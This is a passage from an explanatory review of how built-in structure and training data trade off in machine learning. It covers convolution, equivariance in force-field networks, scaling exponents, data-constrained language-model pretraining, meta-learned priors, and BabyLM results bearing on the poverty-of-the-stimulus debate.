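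Compression bounds are the best reply, because they apply to single functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object in a footnote that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is again an assumption about the task. But the user doesn't have to make this assumption in advance. The user fixes a language, trains the network, compresses it and calculates the bound. If the task doesn't suit the language, the bound is too weak to be useful, as it is for random labels. Structural risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg and colleagues accept as part of the classical theory, has the same limitation.

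This reply answers the claim that no theorem exists, but it doesn't justify using the word, because the theorem holds for any language fixed in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that soft preferences in general can guarantee against overfitting only if they happen to suit the problem. A good bound shows that a particular network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs or text produces networks that compress so well.

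That explanation has to come from facts about the data. Madhow and Wang's theorem assumes that a small network can compute the target, which has to be checked separately for each kind of task. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have distinctive statistical regularities, which deep networks are well suited to finding.

There is also evidence that the networks' bias comes from particular design choices. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues reproduced Chiang and colleagues' results with a different loss function, but could not do so with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues (2025) reported that networks with ReLU units, the standard type, are close to the best choice for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

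## What happens in experiments when built-in structure is exchanged for data?

Designers often build structure into a network, and researchers can then measure how many fewer training examples the network needs. The best-known case is the convolutional network. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears.

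A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, because training could set some of its weights to zero and others equal to each other. A proof that the fully connected network needs more examples therefore has to consider how it learns as well as what it can represent.

### A proof that convolution saves examples

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that a convolutional network can learn a simple task from fewer examples than a fully connected one. Each instance has d independent, normally distributed features, and its label is positive if the first half of the features has a larger sum of squares than the second half. To get its error below a certain fixed level, a fully connected network trained by SGD needs a number of examples proportional to d², however wide or deep it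 is, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

The argument uses a rotation of all the training and test instances around the origin of the d-dimensional space. A fully connected network starts by multiplying its inputs by weights, so rotating the instances has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights the other way. The usual random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and each step of SGD preserves this equivalence. The network therefore learns the rotated task exactly as well as the original.

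A learner like this can succeed on the original task only if it can succeed on every rotated version of it, so it is effectively choosing among all the rotated targets. Specifying a rotation takes about d²/2 numbers, so the number of clearly different targets grows exponentially with d². Each label provides at most one bit, so the learner needs on the order of d² labels. The convolutional network in the proof is built to add up the squares within each half and then combine the two sums, so it has only a few numbers to learn.

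In a version with numerical labels, the target is a weighted sum of the squares of the d features, with unknown weights. A convolutional network needs at most d examples, one for each weight. With 100 features, a fully connected network needs at least 4,634 examples to reduce its squared error to a tenth of the error from always predicting zero.

The result depends on the training method. Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the rotation argument no longer applies. But a fully connected network trained with Adam still has no built-in information about which features are neighbours. Li and colleagues consider a row of d pixels, two of them white. The task is to determine whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels, the fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to get its error below a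 quarter, while a convolutional network needs seven to learn the task perfectly with 95 per cent confidence. With Adam, the gap grows with d instead of d².

### How much data a symmetry saves

Convolution is one way to build in a symmetry, a change to the input that either leaves the correct answer the same or alters it in a known way. A network is invariant if its output stays the same under the change, and equivariant if its output changes to match. For example, rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same but turns the forces on its atoms, so the energy is invariant and the forces are equivariant. Mathematicians call the full set of such changes a group.

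In the best case, a finite symmetry divides the data needed by the size of its group. If an instance has five features and their order doesn't matter, one label determines the labels of up to 120 instances, one for each ordering of the features. The number is smaller when some features have the same value, because some orderings are then identical.

| Values per feature | Possible instances | Instances that differ by more than order | Ratio |
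|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,002 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 92 million | 109 |

With binary features, the symmetry reduces the 2^32 possible functions to 2^6, so a learner needs only 6 bits from the data instead of 32 to identify the target. The saving in examples is far below a factor of 120 and approaches it only as the features take more values. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves a similar result for kernel methods, which predict by combining smooth functions centered on the training examples. The saving approaches the size of the group as the training set grows, and under the paper's assumptions no method can do better.

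Rotations form an infinite group, so dividing by its size makes no sense. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out the saving for this case too. For a given level of noise, the error is proportional to

(V/n)^(2s/(2s + d)),

where n is the number of examples and s measures the smoothness of the target. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of instances after merging those that the symmetry makes equivalent. A finite group divides V by its size, which has the same effect as multiplying n. A continuous group can also lower d, which changes the exponent.

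For a quantity that varies over the surface of a globe, with s = 2 and no symmetry, d is 2 and the exponent is 2/3, so reducing the error tenfold takes 32 times as many examples. If the quantity depends only on latitude, d is 1 and the exponent is 4/5, so the same reduction takes 18 times as many.

If structure only divides the error by a constant, some fixed multiple of the data can always replace it. If structure also raises the exponent, that multiple keeps growing as the amount of data increases. For example, two learners with exponents of 0.31 and 0.75 might have equal errors at 1,000 examples. When the second has 10,000 examples, the first needs 26 times as many to match it, and when the second has 100,000, the first needs about 690 times as many.

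### Image classifiers

For years the main evidence that data could replace convolution came from vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other from the first layer on, so they assume much less about which parts of an image belong together. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested them in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2021). Transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When first trained on about 300 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54 for BiT-L, a convolutional network trained on the same images.

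Later work weakened the conclusion that convolution helps only when data is limited. In *Training data-efficient image transformers*, Hugo Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained the same transformer architecture on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, but with much stronger augmentation and regularisation. Accuracy for a medium-sized model rose from 77.9 to 83.1 per cent, so better training achieved much of the improvement that had seemed to require more data.

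CoAtNet, a hybrid from Zihang Dai and colleagues (2021), puts convolutional layers before transformer layers. It reached 88.56 per cent accuracy after training on 13 million images, so restoring some convolution reduced the data needed by a factor of 23. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues found that purely convolutional networks trained on about four billion images matched vision transformers trained with similar computing power, so convolution was no longer a large advantage at that scale, but it was not a handicap either.

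Networks can also learn symmetries that nobody built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how consistently image classifiers respond to slight shifts and rotations of an image. Larger datasets, larger models and modern training methods improved consistency much more than an architectural change designed for that purpose. However, the learned symmetry was less exact on test images than on training images, and even less exact on unusual images.

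Designers can also teach a model a symmetry through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples with the appropriate labels. This needs no new measurements, but it is still an inductive bias because the designer has to know which transformations leave the label unchanged. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) compared augmentation with invariant architectures by the amount of extra data each was worth. Augmentation was worth more on small datasets, but the two scaled in opposite ways as the datasets grew.

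### Molecules and forces

Molecules have exact symmetries, whereas those of images are only approximate (a 6 turned upside down is a 9). Data on molecules is also slow to produce, because chemists have to calculate each molecule's energy and forces from quantum mechanics. They therefore train networks on a limited number of these calculations and use the networks to predict the rest.

*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) describes NequIP, a network that stores vectors and more complex geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule. The researchers trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier method trained on 133,500. With training weighted towards forces, NequIP's force errors were between 10 and 13 meV/Å, while DeepMD's were between 25 and 43.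 DeepMD had lower energy errors in all four types of sample, by a factor of more than ten in two.

This thousandfold reduction in training data therefore applies only to forces, and the two methods compared differ in many ways besides symmetry. The reduction was smaller against another earlier network, which had used 1,303 structures of water. NequIP's force error was slightly higher than that network's with 100 structures and lower with 250, so NequIP needed between five and 13 times fewer structures to match it.

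In a more controlled test, Batzner and colleagues removed the vectors from NequIP, leaving only quantities that don't change under rotation. On 1,000 structures of aspirin, this raised the force error from 12.9 to 41.9 meV/Å. On water, with between 10 and 1,000 structures, the full network's error also fell faster than the reduced network's as data increased. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that different methods usually shift the learning curve without changing its slope. Adding geometric quantities more complex than vectors lowered the error further but didn't change the slope.

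The reduced network also has the rotational symmetry, since it predicts the same energy for every rotated copy of a molecule. So the symmetry restriction alone can't explain the steeper curve, which more likely comes from the directional information that vectors carry between atoms.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, repeated the comparison with up to 34 million molecules, training the network on each one once. They fitted the error as a sum of two terms, one that falls as the amount of data grows and one that falls as the network grows. The table gives the exponent of the data term and the increase in data that would halve the error if the network were large enough.

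| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| eSEN | higher-order quantities | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

The differences in slope are large, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales. But the last three networks all have the same rotational symmetry, and their exponents still range from 0.39 to 0.75. The theory also predicts a much smaller effect. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotations remove three of them. For a target with smoothness 40, Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula would raise the exponent only from 0.57 to 0.58. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the change is too large for a reduction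 in dimension to explain and call for a new theory. Their results also conflict with NequIP's, where higher-order quantities only shifted the curve, because here the network that uses them has the steepest slope.

### Data and computing power give different slopes

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, used a different physical task, in which a network sees colliding objects at two moments and has to predict their positions at a third. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. The equivariant network had about half the error at every level of computing power they tested. Both errors fell at similar rates as computing power increased, with exponents of 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.24 for the equivariant one, a difference within the uncertainty of the fits. These results suggest that the built-in structure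 reduces error by a constant factor, and that the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computing power to match the equivariant one.

The same fits also show a large change in slope. The equivariant transformer had a higher exponent for training data than the ordinary one (0.73 against 0.38) but a lower exponent for model size (0.35 against 0.91). If the designer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, the error falls with exponent αβ/(α + β), where α is the exponent for size and β the exponent for data. The two changes nearly cancel in this formula. In the force-field study both exponents rose, so the exponent for computing power rose too, from 0.14 to 0.40. Whether structure shifts a curve or steepens it can therefore depend on which resource is scarce.

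The factor of 13 counts arithmetic operations, and hardware doesn't run all operations equally fast. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. An equivariant network with slow code might therefore lose most of its advantage.

### What augmentation recovers

Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of training data over five orders of magnitude while holding computing power fixed. With little data, the equivariant transformer's lead over the ordinary one widened substantially. The gap closed when the ordinary transformer was trained with augmentation, seeing each example thousands of times with a new random rotation, reflection and shift each time. With enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference.

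So augmentation replaces built-in structure with computing power more than with data. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computing power it would take to learn each symmetry this way, assuming that a network needs a transformed copy for about every 0.1 ångström of movement.

| Symmetry | Copies needed of each structure |
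|---|---|
| Mirror inversion | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 |

The estimates help to explain current practice. Almost all networks for this task have symmetry under reordering built in, while several recent ones learn symmetry under rotation from data. Large datasets make that easier because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

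Bigi and colleagues trained such a network, with 730 million weights and no built-in rotational symmetry, on several large collections of materials. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, the equivariant network with the steepest curve in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. On a collection of molecules, a smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. The smaller version was trained for three times as many passes through the data, but the researchers estimate that the total computation was about the same.

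This is hard to reconcile with a gap that keeps widening. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained their unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1 per cent of their data, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew with computing power. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different unconstrained networks. Bigi and colleagues' network is based on a transformer, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose a simpler design after finding that standard transformers became unstable as they grew. If so, the exponent of 0.31 may apply only to the simpler design, not to unconstrained networks in general.

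Designers can also add a term to the training objective that penalises departures from symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that this slightly improved the slope for data but not the slope for computing power, and that it used six times as much computation per example. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports better results with a different objective, which often beat augmentation by a large margin and came close to the best equivariant networks.

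### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should stop building their knowledge of a problem into their systems. He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, and general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better.

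The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks, one of the main successes of learning in vision, depend on a symmetry that people built in, and argued that human ingenuity had moved from designing features to designing networks. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected in another essay that year that the lesson holds only where data is plentiful, and that human knowledge has to make up for the missing data elsewhere.

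If structure halves the error at every budget, the structured learner always stays ahead, so a constant-factor saving doesn't by itself support Sutton's argument. The general method can overtake it only if the structure slows down computation or excludes the best hypotheses. Hand-written rules about chess or speech probably did exclude them, because the rules were only roughly correct. More data removes estimation error but not the approximation error that such rules introduce. The rotational symmetry of molecules is exact, so building it in adds no approximation error, and the disagreement over it is mostly about speed. This explanation also fits the results in vision, where convolution is a mild, nearly correct assumption that runs fast, and convolutional networks have remained competitive.

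### When data is scarcer than computing power

Sutton's argument also depends on the supply of data keeping pace with computing power, which it no longer does for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3 per cent.

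The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. In a version space, repeating an example rules out no further hypotheses. Repetition helps a neural network because a single pass of gradient descent leaves much of the information in an example unused. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how long this benefit lasts. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five passes when training used 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten when it used 300. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to four for one with two billion.

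Past that point, repetition does harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text did worse. The model starts to fit chance patterns in its training text, and it needs a stronger bias against doing so.

Kim and colleagues supplied inductive bias through weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training and so favours solutions with small weights. They trained models on only 200 million tokens and set no limit on computing power. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. They estimate that with this setting, arbitrarily large models would reach a loss that the standard recipe could match only with 2.29 times as much text, and that averaging the predictions of many separately trained models would raise this figure to 5.17. Both figures are extrapolations to infinite size.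 The models they actually trained reached 2.09 and 3.75.

Running an average of many models takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues trained one small model on a mixture of the original text and text that an ensemble of eight models had generated. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size.

Weak regularisation can also make a different type of model look more data-efficient than it is. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden words, whereas ordinary ones predict the next word. Several groups had reported that diffusion models do better when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay. The loss was 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's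 loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the true loss, so the two were about equal, and most of the apparent advantage came from poor regularisation of the ordinary model.

Hiding words still helped the ordinary model a little when Xu and colleagues added a second training objective, predicting the next word with some of the earlier words randomly hidden. The gain was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text, and it was greater for larger models, which have more capacity to memorise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from updating the weights after smaller batches of text, which makes training noisier, and from joining documents differently on each pass.

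All these methods make the model favour some functions over others, but none removes a function from its hypothesis space, as convolution or an equivariant layer does. They also seem to shift the learning curve without steepening it. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and for all three recipes (standard, strongly regularised and averaged) the loss fell towards similar limits with exponents of 0.23 or 0.24. If that pattern continued, the averaged models would keep their fivefold advantage at any scale. But each curve is based on only four amounts of text, and the largest is roughly a ten-thousandth of what today's large models train on.

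## Can the bias itself be learned from data?

People used what they already knew about images and molecules to build convolution and rotational symmetry into networks. A learner trained on many related tasks can sometimes find a suitable bias from those tasks. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) works out how many tasks this takes and how many examples of each.

### Choosing a hypothesis space from several tasks

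In Baxter's model, the designer supplies a family of hypothesis spaces instead of a single space. A source produces n tasks at random, and the learner gets m examples of each. The learner then picks the space whose best hypotheses have the lowest average training error across the n tasks. The aim is for this space to also contain good hypotheses for new tasks from the same source. For example, removing small rotations and shifts from an image makes every handwritten character easier to recognise, so a learner could learn this step from some characters and use it for others.

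A counting argument shows why each task needs fewer examples when there are more tasks. Suppose the family contains F spaces of S hypotheses each, the labels are correct, and one of the spaces contains all the targets. The learner chooses a space and then a hypothesis for each task, so it has at most F × S^n options. An option with an average true error above ε fits all nm examples with probability less than e^(−εnm). As with a single task, adding up these probabilities gives the number of examples per task that is enough:

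m ≥ (ln S + (ln F + ln(1/δ)) / n) / ε.

Each task needs enough examples to identify its own hypothesis, but examples from all the tasks can be pooled to identify the space. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a space in the family and 20 more to specify a hypothesis in that space. The table shows how many examples are enough for an average error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
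|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,101 | 7,101 |
| 10 | 835 | 8,350 |
| 100 | 209 | 20,900 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 146,000 |

Learning ten tasks separately would take about 71,000 examples. Once the learner has the right space, a new task takes only 169.

Baxter proves bounds of this kind for infinite families too. In the main example, a neural network with W weights computes k features that all the tasks share, and each task has its own weighted sum of those features. Ignoring constants, it is enough to have

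n ≥ (W ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε² tasks and

m ≥ ((k + 1 + W/n) ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)/n) / ε² examples of each.

Here ε is the most by which the average error on new tasks may exceed the average training error. For a fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed per task falls roughly as k + W/n, approaching the number needed when the features are already known. If the tasks share no weights, W is zero and extra tasks don't help.

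The bound on n exists because each task is in effect a single example of what the source produces. With the 1,000-bit family, even a learner given the exact target of every training task would need about 7,000 tasks for 95 per cent confidence that its space contained the targets of at least nine in ten new tasks. Baxter's general theorem, which allows for noise and for spaces without perfect hypotheses, gives a figure of nearly 18 million. Real problems can need far fewer tasks. Baxter describes an experiment with Peter Bartlett in which a system learned a measure of distance between images from 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

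### A prior over priors

Statisticians had a Bayesian version of this idea before Baxter. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the learner weights several priors and uses related tasks to update the weights.

Nelson Goodman illustrated the idea with bags of marbles. Suppose one prior says that each bag holds a single colour, black or white with equal probability, and another says that every bag is an even mixture. If a learner gives the two priors equal weight and draws a black marble from a new bag, it expects the next one from that bag to be black with probability 0.75.

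If the learner had first drawn two marbles from each of four other bags, and each pair had matched, the odds in favour of the first prior would be 16 to 1. This is because a matching pair is certain under the first prior and has a probability of 1/2 under the second. After drawing one black marble from a fifth bag, the learner would then expect the next to be black with probability 0.97. Drawing only one marble from each bag would not have helped it choose between the priors, however many bags it used, because under both priors the first marble is black half the time.

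Linda Smith and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 17-month-old children in 2002. Over several weeks they taught the children names for four invented kinds of object, using two examples of each. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in other ways. When the children later heard a new name for an unfamiliar object, they applied it to other objects of that shape, which children of that age don't usually do. In 2007, Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed that a hierarchical Bayesian model can learn the same preference from the same few examples. Each name corresponds to a bag of marbles, and shape corresponds to the marbles' colour.

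### The poverty of the stimulus

The longest-running argument over whether bias is learned or innate is about language. English speakers know that "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" is a proper question and that "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" is not. Yet children get little evidence about the second from everyday conversation.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that to learn such rules, children must have innate constraints specific to language, called Universal Grammar, that limit their hypothesis space. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) summarises his argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus. What a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, but children reliably settle on grammars with the same complex rules.

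Both sides accept that children need some bias, but they disagree about whether it has to be specific to language. Several researchers have argued that large language models refute Chomsky, because the models learn grammar without being given a language-specific bias.

Language models get far more data than children do. Bazin and colleagues cite studies suggesting that children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) puts the training set of a modern language model at tens of trillions of words. At that rate of about ten million words a year, a child would need a million years to hear ten trillion.

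### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, removes most of this difference. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that the organisers now also limit training to the equivalent of ten passes through the full word allowance.

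The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and individual people score around 90. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million.

Models do worse on the rarer constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. On a test of these, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent overall and barely beat chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't fix the problem with questions. It also isn't clear that models benefit from the kind of language children hear, since GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on that much Wikipedia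 text.

The most effective entries in 2025 changed the network's architecture or its training objective. Presenting the text in a planned order was more popular but generally helped less. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. As of 6 May, the best scores on each language's version of BLiMP were 80.75 per cent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026). The English score was still below GPT-BERT's.

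Researchers disagree about what these results mean for Chomsky's argument. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a cognitively plausible way. Bazin and colleagues answer that the models still fail on the constructions in dispute, so the results don't refute Chomsky. They add that these failures don't show Universal Grammar is necessary either.

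That seems right, because the experiments test only the biases of current networks, and a different general-purpose bias might do better. The comparison with children is also imperfect. A model has the advantage that it can read its text ten times, but it has no caregiver who points at things while talking.

### Distilling a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network a better bias before training it on English. They started with a prior over formal languages that favoured those with short definitions. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

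They drew thousands of languages from this prior and used them to adjust the network's starting weights. In each round, they trained a copy of the network on some strings from one language and tested how well it predicted others. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) then changed the original's starting weights so that a new copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

Networks trained with MAML may have a division of labour similar to the one in Baxter's example. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the reusable features were mostly in the body of the network and changed little during a new task, while most of the adaptation took place near the output.

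McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 formal languages that were new to it. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many as the program. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, whereas their network took at most two and a half minutes.

The network was also fast enough to train on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, but the benefit there was much smaller. The table compares perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

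| Network and training text | Ordinary start | Distilled prior |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1/32 of the text | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Large network, half the text | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Large network, all the text | 19.75 | 19.67 |

Training on all of the text instead of half reduced the large ordinary network's perplexity by 3.65. By a rough interpolation, the distilled prior helped as much as about 13 per cent more text when the network had half the text, and about 2 per cent more when it had all of it. The prior helped most where English resembles the formal languages, for example with repeated phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

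*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method gives the network a good starting point, not a prior. A prior keeps influencing the choice of hypothesis throughout training, but this network is trained on the ordinary objective. McCoy and Griffiths trained it for only 6 to 15 passes on each language. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it overfitted on all 56 languages.

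They also question the original score, which counted only the 25 most frequent strings. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, with at most 16 As each, the network got a perfect score. But it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had found the exact rule.

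Only about one string in five million in this language has more than 38 As, so these mistakes hardly affect the true error. But the network's average loss over the whole language was 12 per cent above the optimum, so it was also worse on more common strings. A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't support the claim about learning English rapidly.

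The objection that this isn't a prior is partly about terminology, because the starting weights still affect which hypothesis the network reaches and so are an inductive bias in the sense used here. Counting up to 38 after seeing at most 16 also takes more than memorisation. But the tests show that the network didn't acquire the prior's preference for exact rules, and that longer training can weaken whatever it did acquire.

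### Where does the task begin?

Whether pretraining data count as data or as bias depends on which task we start counting from. Suppose a learner with the 1,000-bit family finds a good space after 7,000 tasks with 140 examples each. A new task then takes 169 examples instead of about 7,100. If we count only the new task, the learner used 169 examples and 1,000 bits of bias. Including the earlier tasks brings the total to nearly a million examples and leaves the choice of family as the only bias.

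Large language models raise the same accounting problem. They can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but they acquire this ability from far more data in pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanisms behind it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and they found that BabyLM models couldn't learn reliably from prompts.

The first stage can use data that contains no language. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a network with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences. A new, randomly generated program produced each sequence, so the network could predict the next byte only by inferring the program's regularities from the preceding bytes. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on Wikipedia text in six languages. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte, no better than guessing. After a million bytes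 of context, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language.

A million bytes of English is about 170,000 words, less than a child hears in a week at ten million words a year. The network had not trained on any text, but the researchers chose the settings of the random programs partly by how well the resulting network predicted real languages, so information about language could still reach it through that choice. Predicting bytes is also a different test from judging the sentences in Chomsky's argument.

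A child learns from its 50 million words with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a language model starts training on its trillions of words with random weights. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure how efficiently each one learns from scratch, unless evolution also counts as part of the child's training.

### No free lunch across tasks

Evolution can't have supplied all the bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch result for a single task also applies to a series of tasks. Suppose there are N tasks, each with n instances and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the complete target functions for m of them. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions agree with what the learner has seen. Each of the k^n possible functions comes next in k^((N−m−1)n) of those sequences.

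The proof treats each task as an instance whose label is the task's entire target function, and then applies the single-task count. For example, suppose a learner has seen nine complete functions of five binary features, all of them conjunctions. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, the chance that the tenth is also a conjunction is still about one in 17.7 million, which is the share of conjunctions among all such functions.

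Baxter's theorems are consistent with this because they also assume that all the tasks come independently from one source and that the designer has supplied a family of spaces. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias" and argues that it is often easier to get right than a single space. The designer only has to assume that a network of a certain shape can compute some useful set of features. But if no space in the family suits the source, the learner can't find one however many tasks it sees.

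The same limit applies to networks trained on artificial sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that fitting such sequences does not determine how the network behaves on unseen inputs, so its success on those inputs must come partly from a bias in the architecture or the training method. In line with this, McCoy and Griffiths found that distillation worked less well with a transformer than with the older type of network they used.

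Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the limit with a simple model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Every day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, a new input always kills 18 in 19 of the surviving creatures, however many days of selection have passed.

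A slight initial bias changes this, because selection amplifies it. Suppose one creature in a million computes f(x) = x, and the rest are spread evenly across all the functions. After five different inputs, about 71 per cent of the survivors compute f(x) = x, and 73 per cent of them survive the sixth input.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in real evolution, the first bias came from chemistry. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the start. This explains how a bias could exist before any learning, but it doesn't show that the bias had to be good, because that also depends on simple functions being useful for survival. Our evidence that they are useful comes from the past, so using it to justify the bias leads back to Hume's problem of induction.

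### Schurz's accessible methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to avoid that circle by arguing that a method need only do nearly as well as the best accessible one. A method is accessible if people can use it, for instance because it is simple or because someone has already developed it. As Ebtekar and colleagues present the argument, no method is best among all mathematically possible methods, but people can use only a few of these. For example, a predictor that contains next year's sports results is a well-defined function, but nobody can use it today.

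A weighted mixture of prediction methods is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best method in it, by the same inequality that Solomonoff's predictor relies on. With 1,000 methods of equal weight, the mixture's total loss on any sequence is at most ten bits more than the best method's. This guarantee doesn't depend on the future resembling the past, and it still gives a reason to trust methods with a good record.

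But if all the accessible methods predict badly, a mixture of them may too. Accessibility also gives no reason to prefer "today will be like yesterday" to "today will be the opposite", because both rules are equally easy to use. We can only compare their past performance, which can mislead. If the first rule is 100 bits ahead when the world changes to suit the second, a mixture of the two can lose about 100 bits more than the second rule before it shifts most of its weight to that rule.

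## When does more data fail to replace inductive bias?

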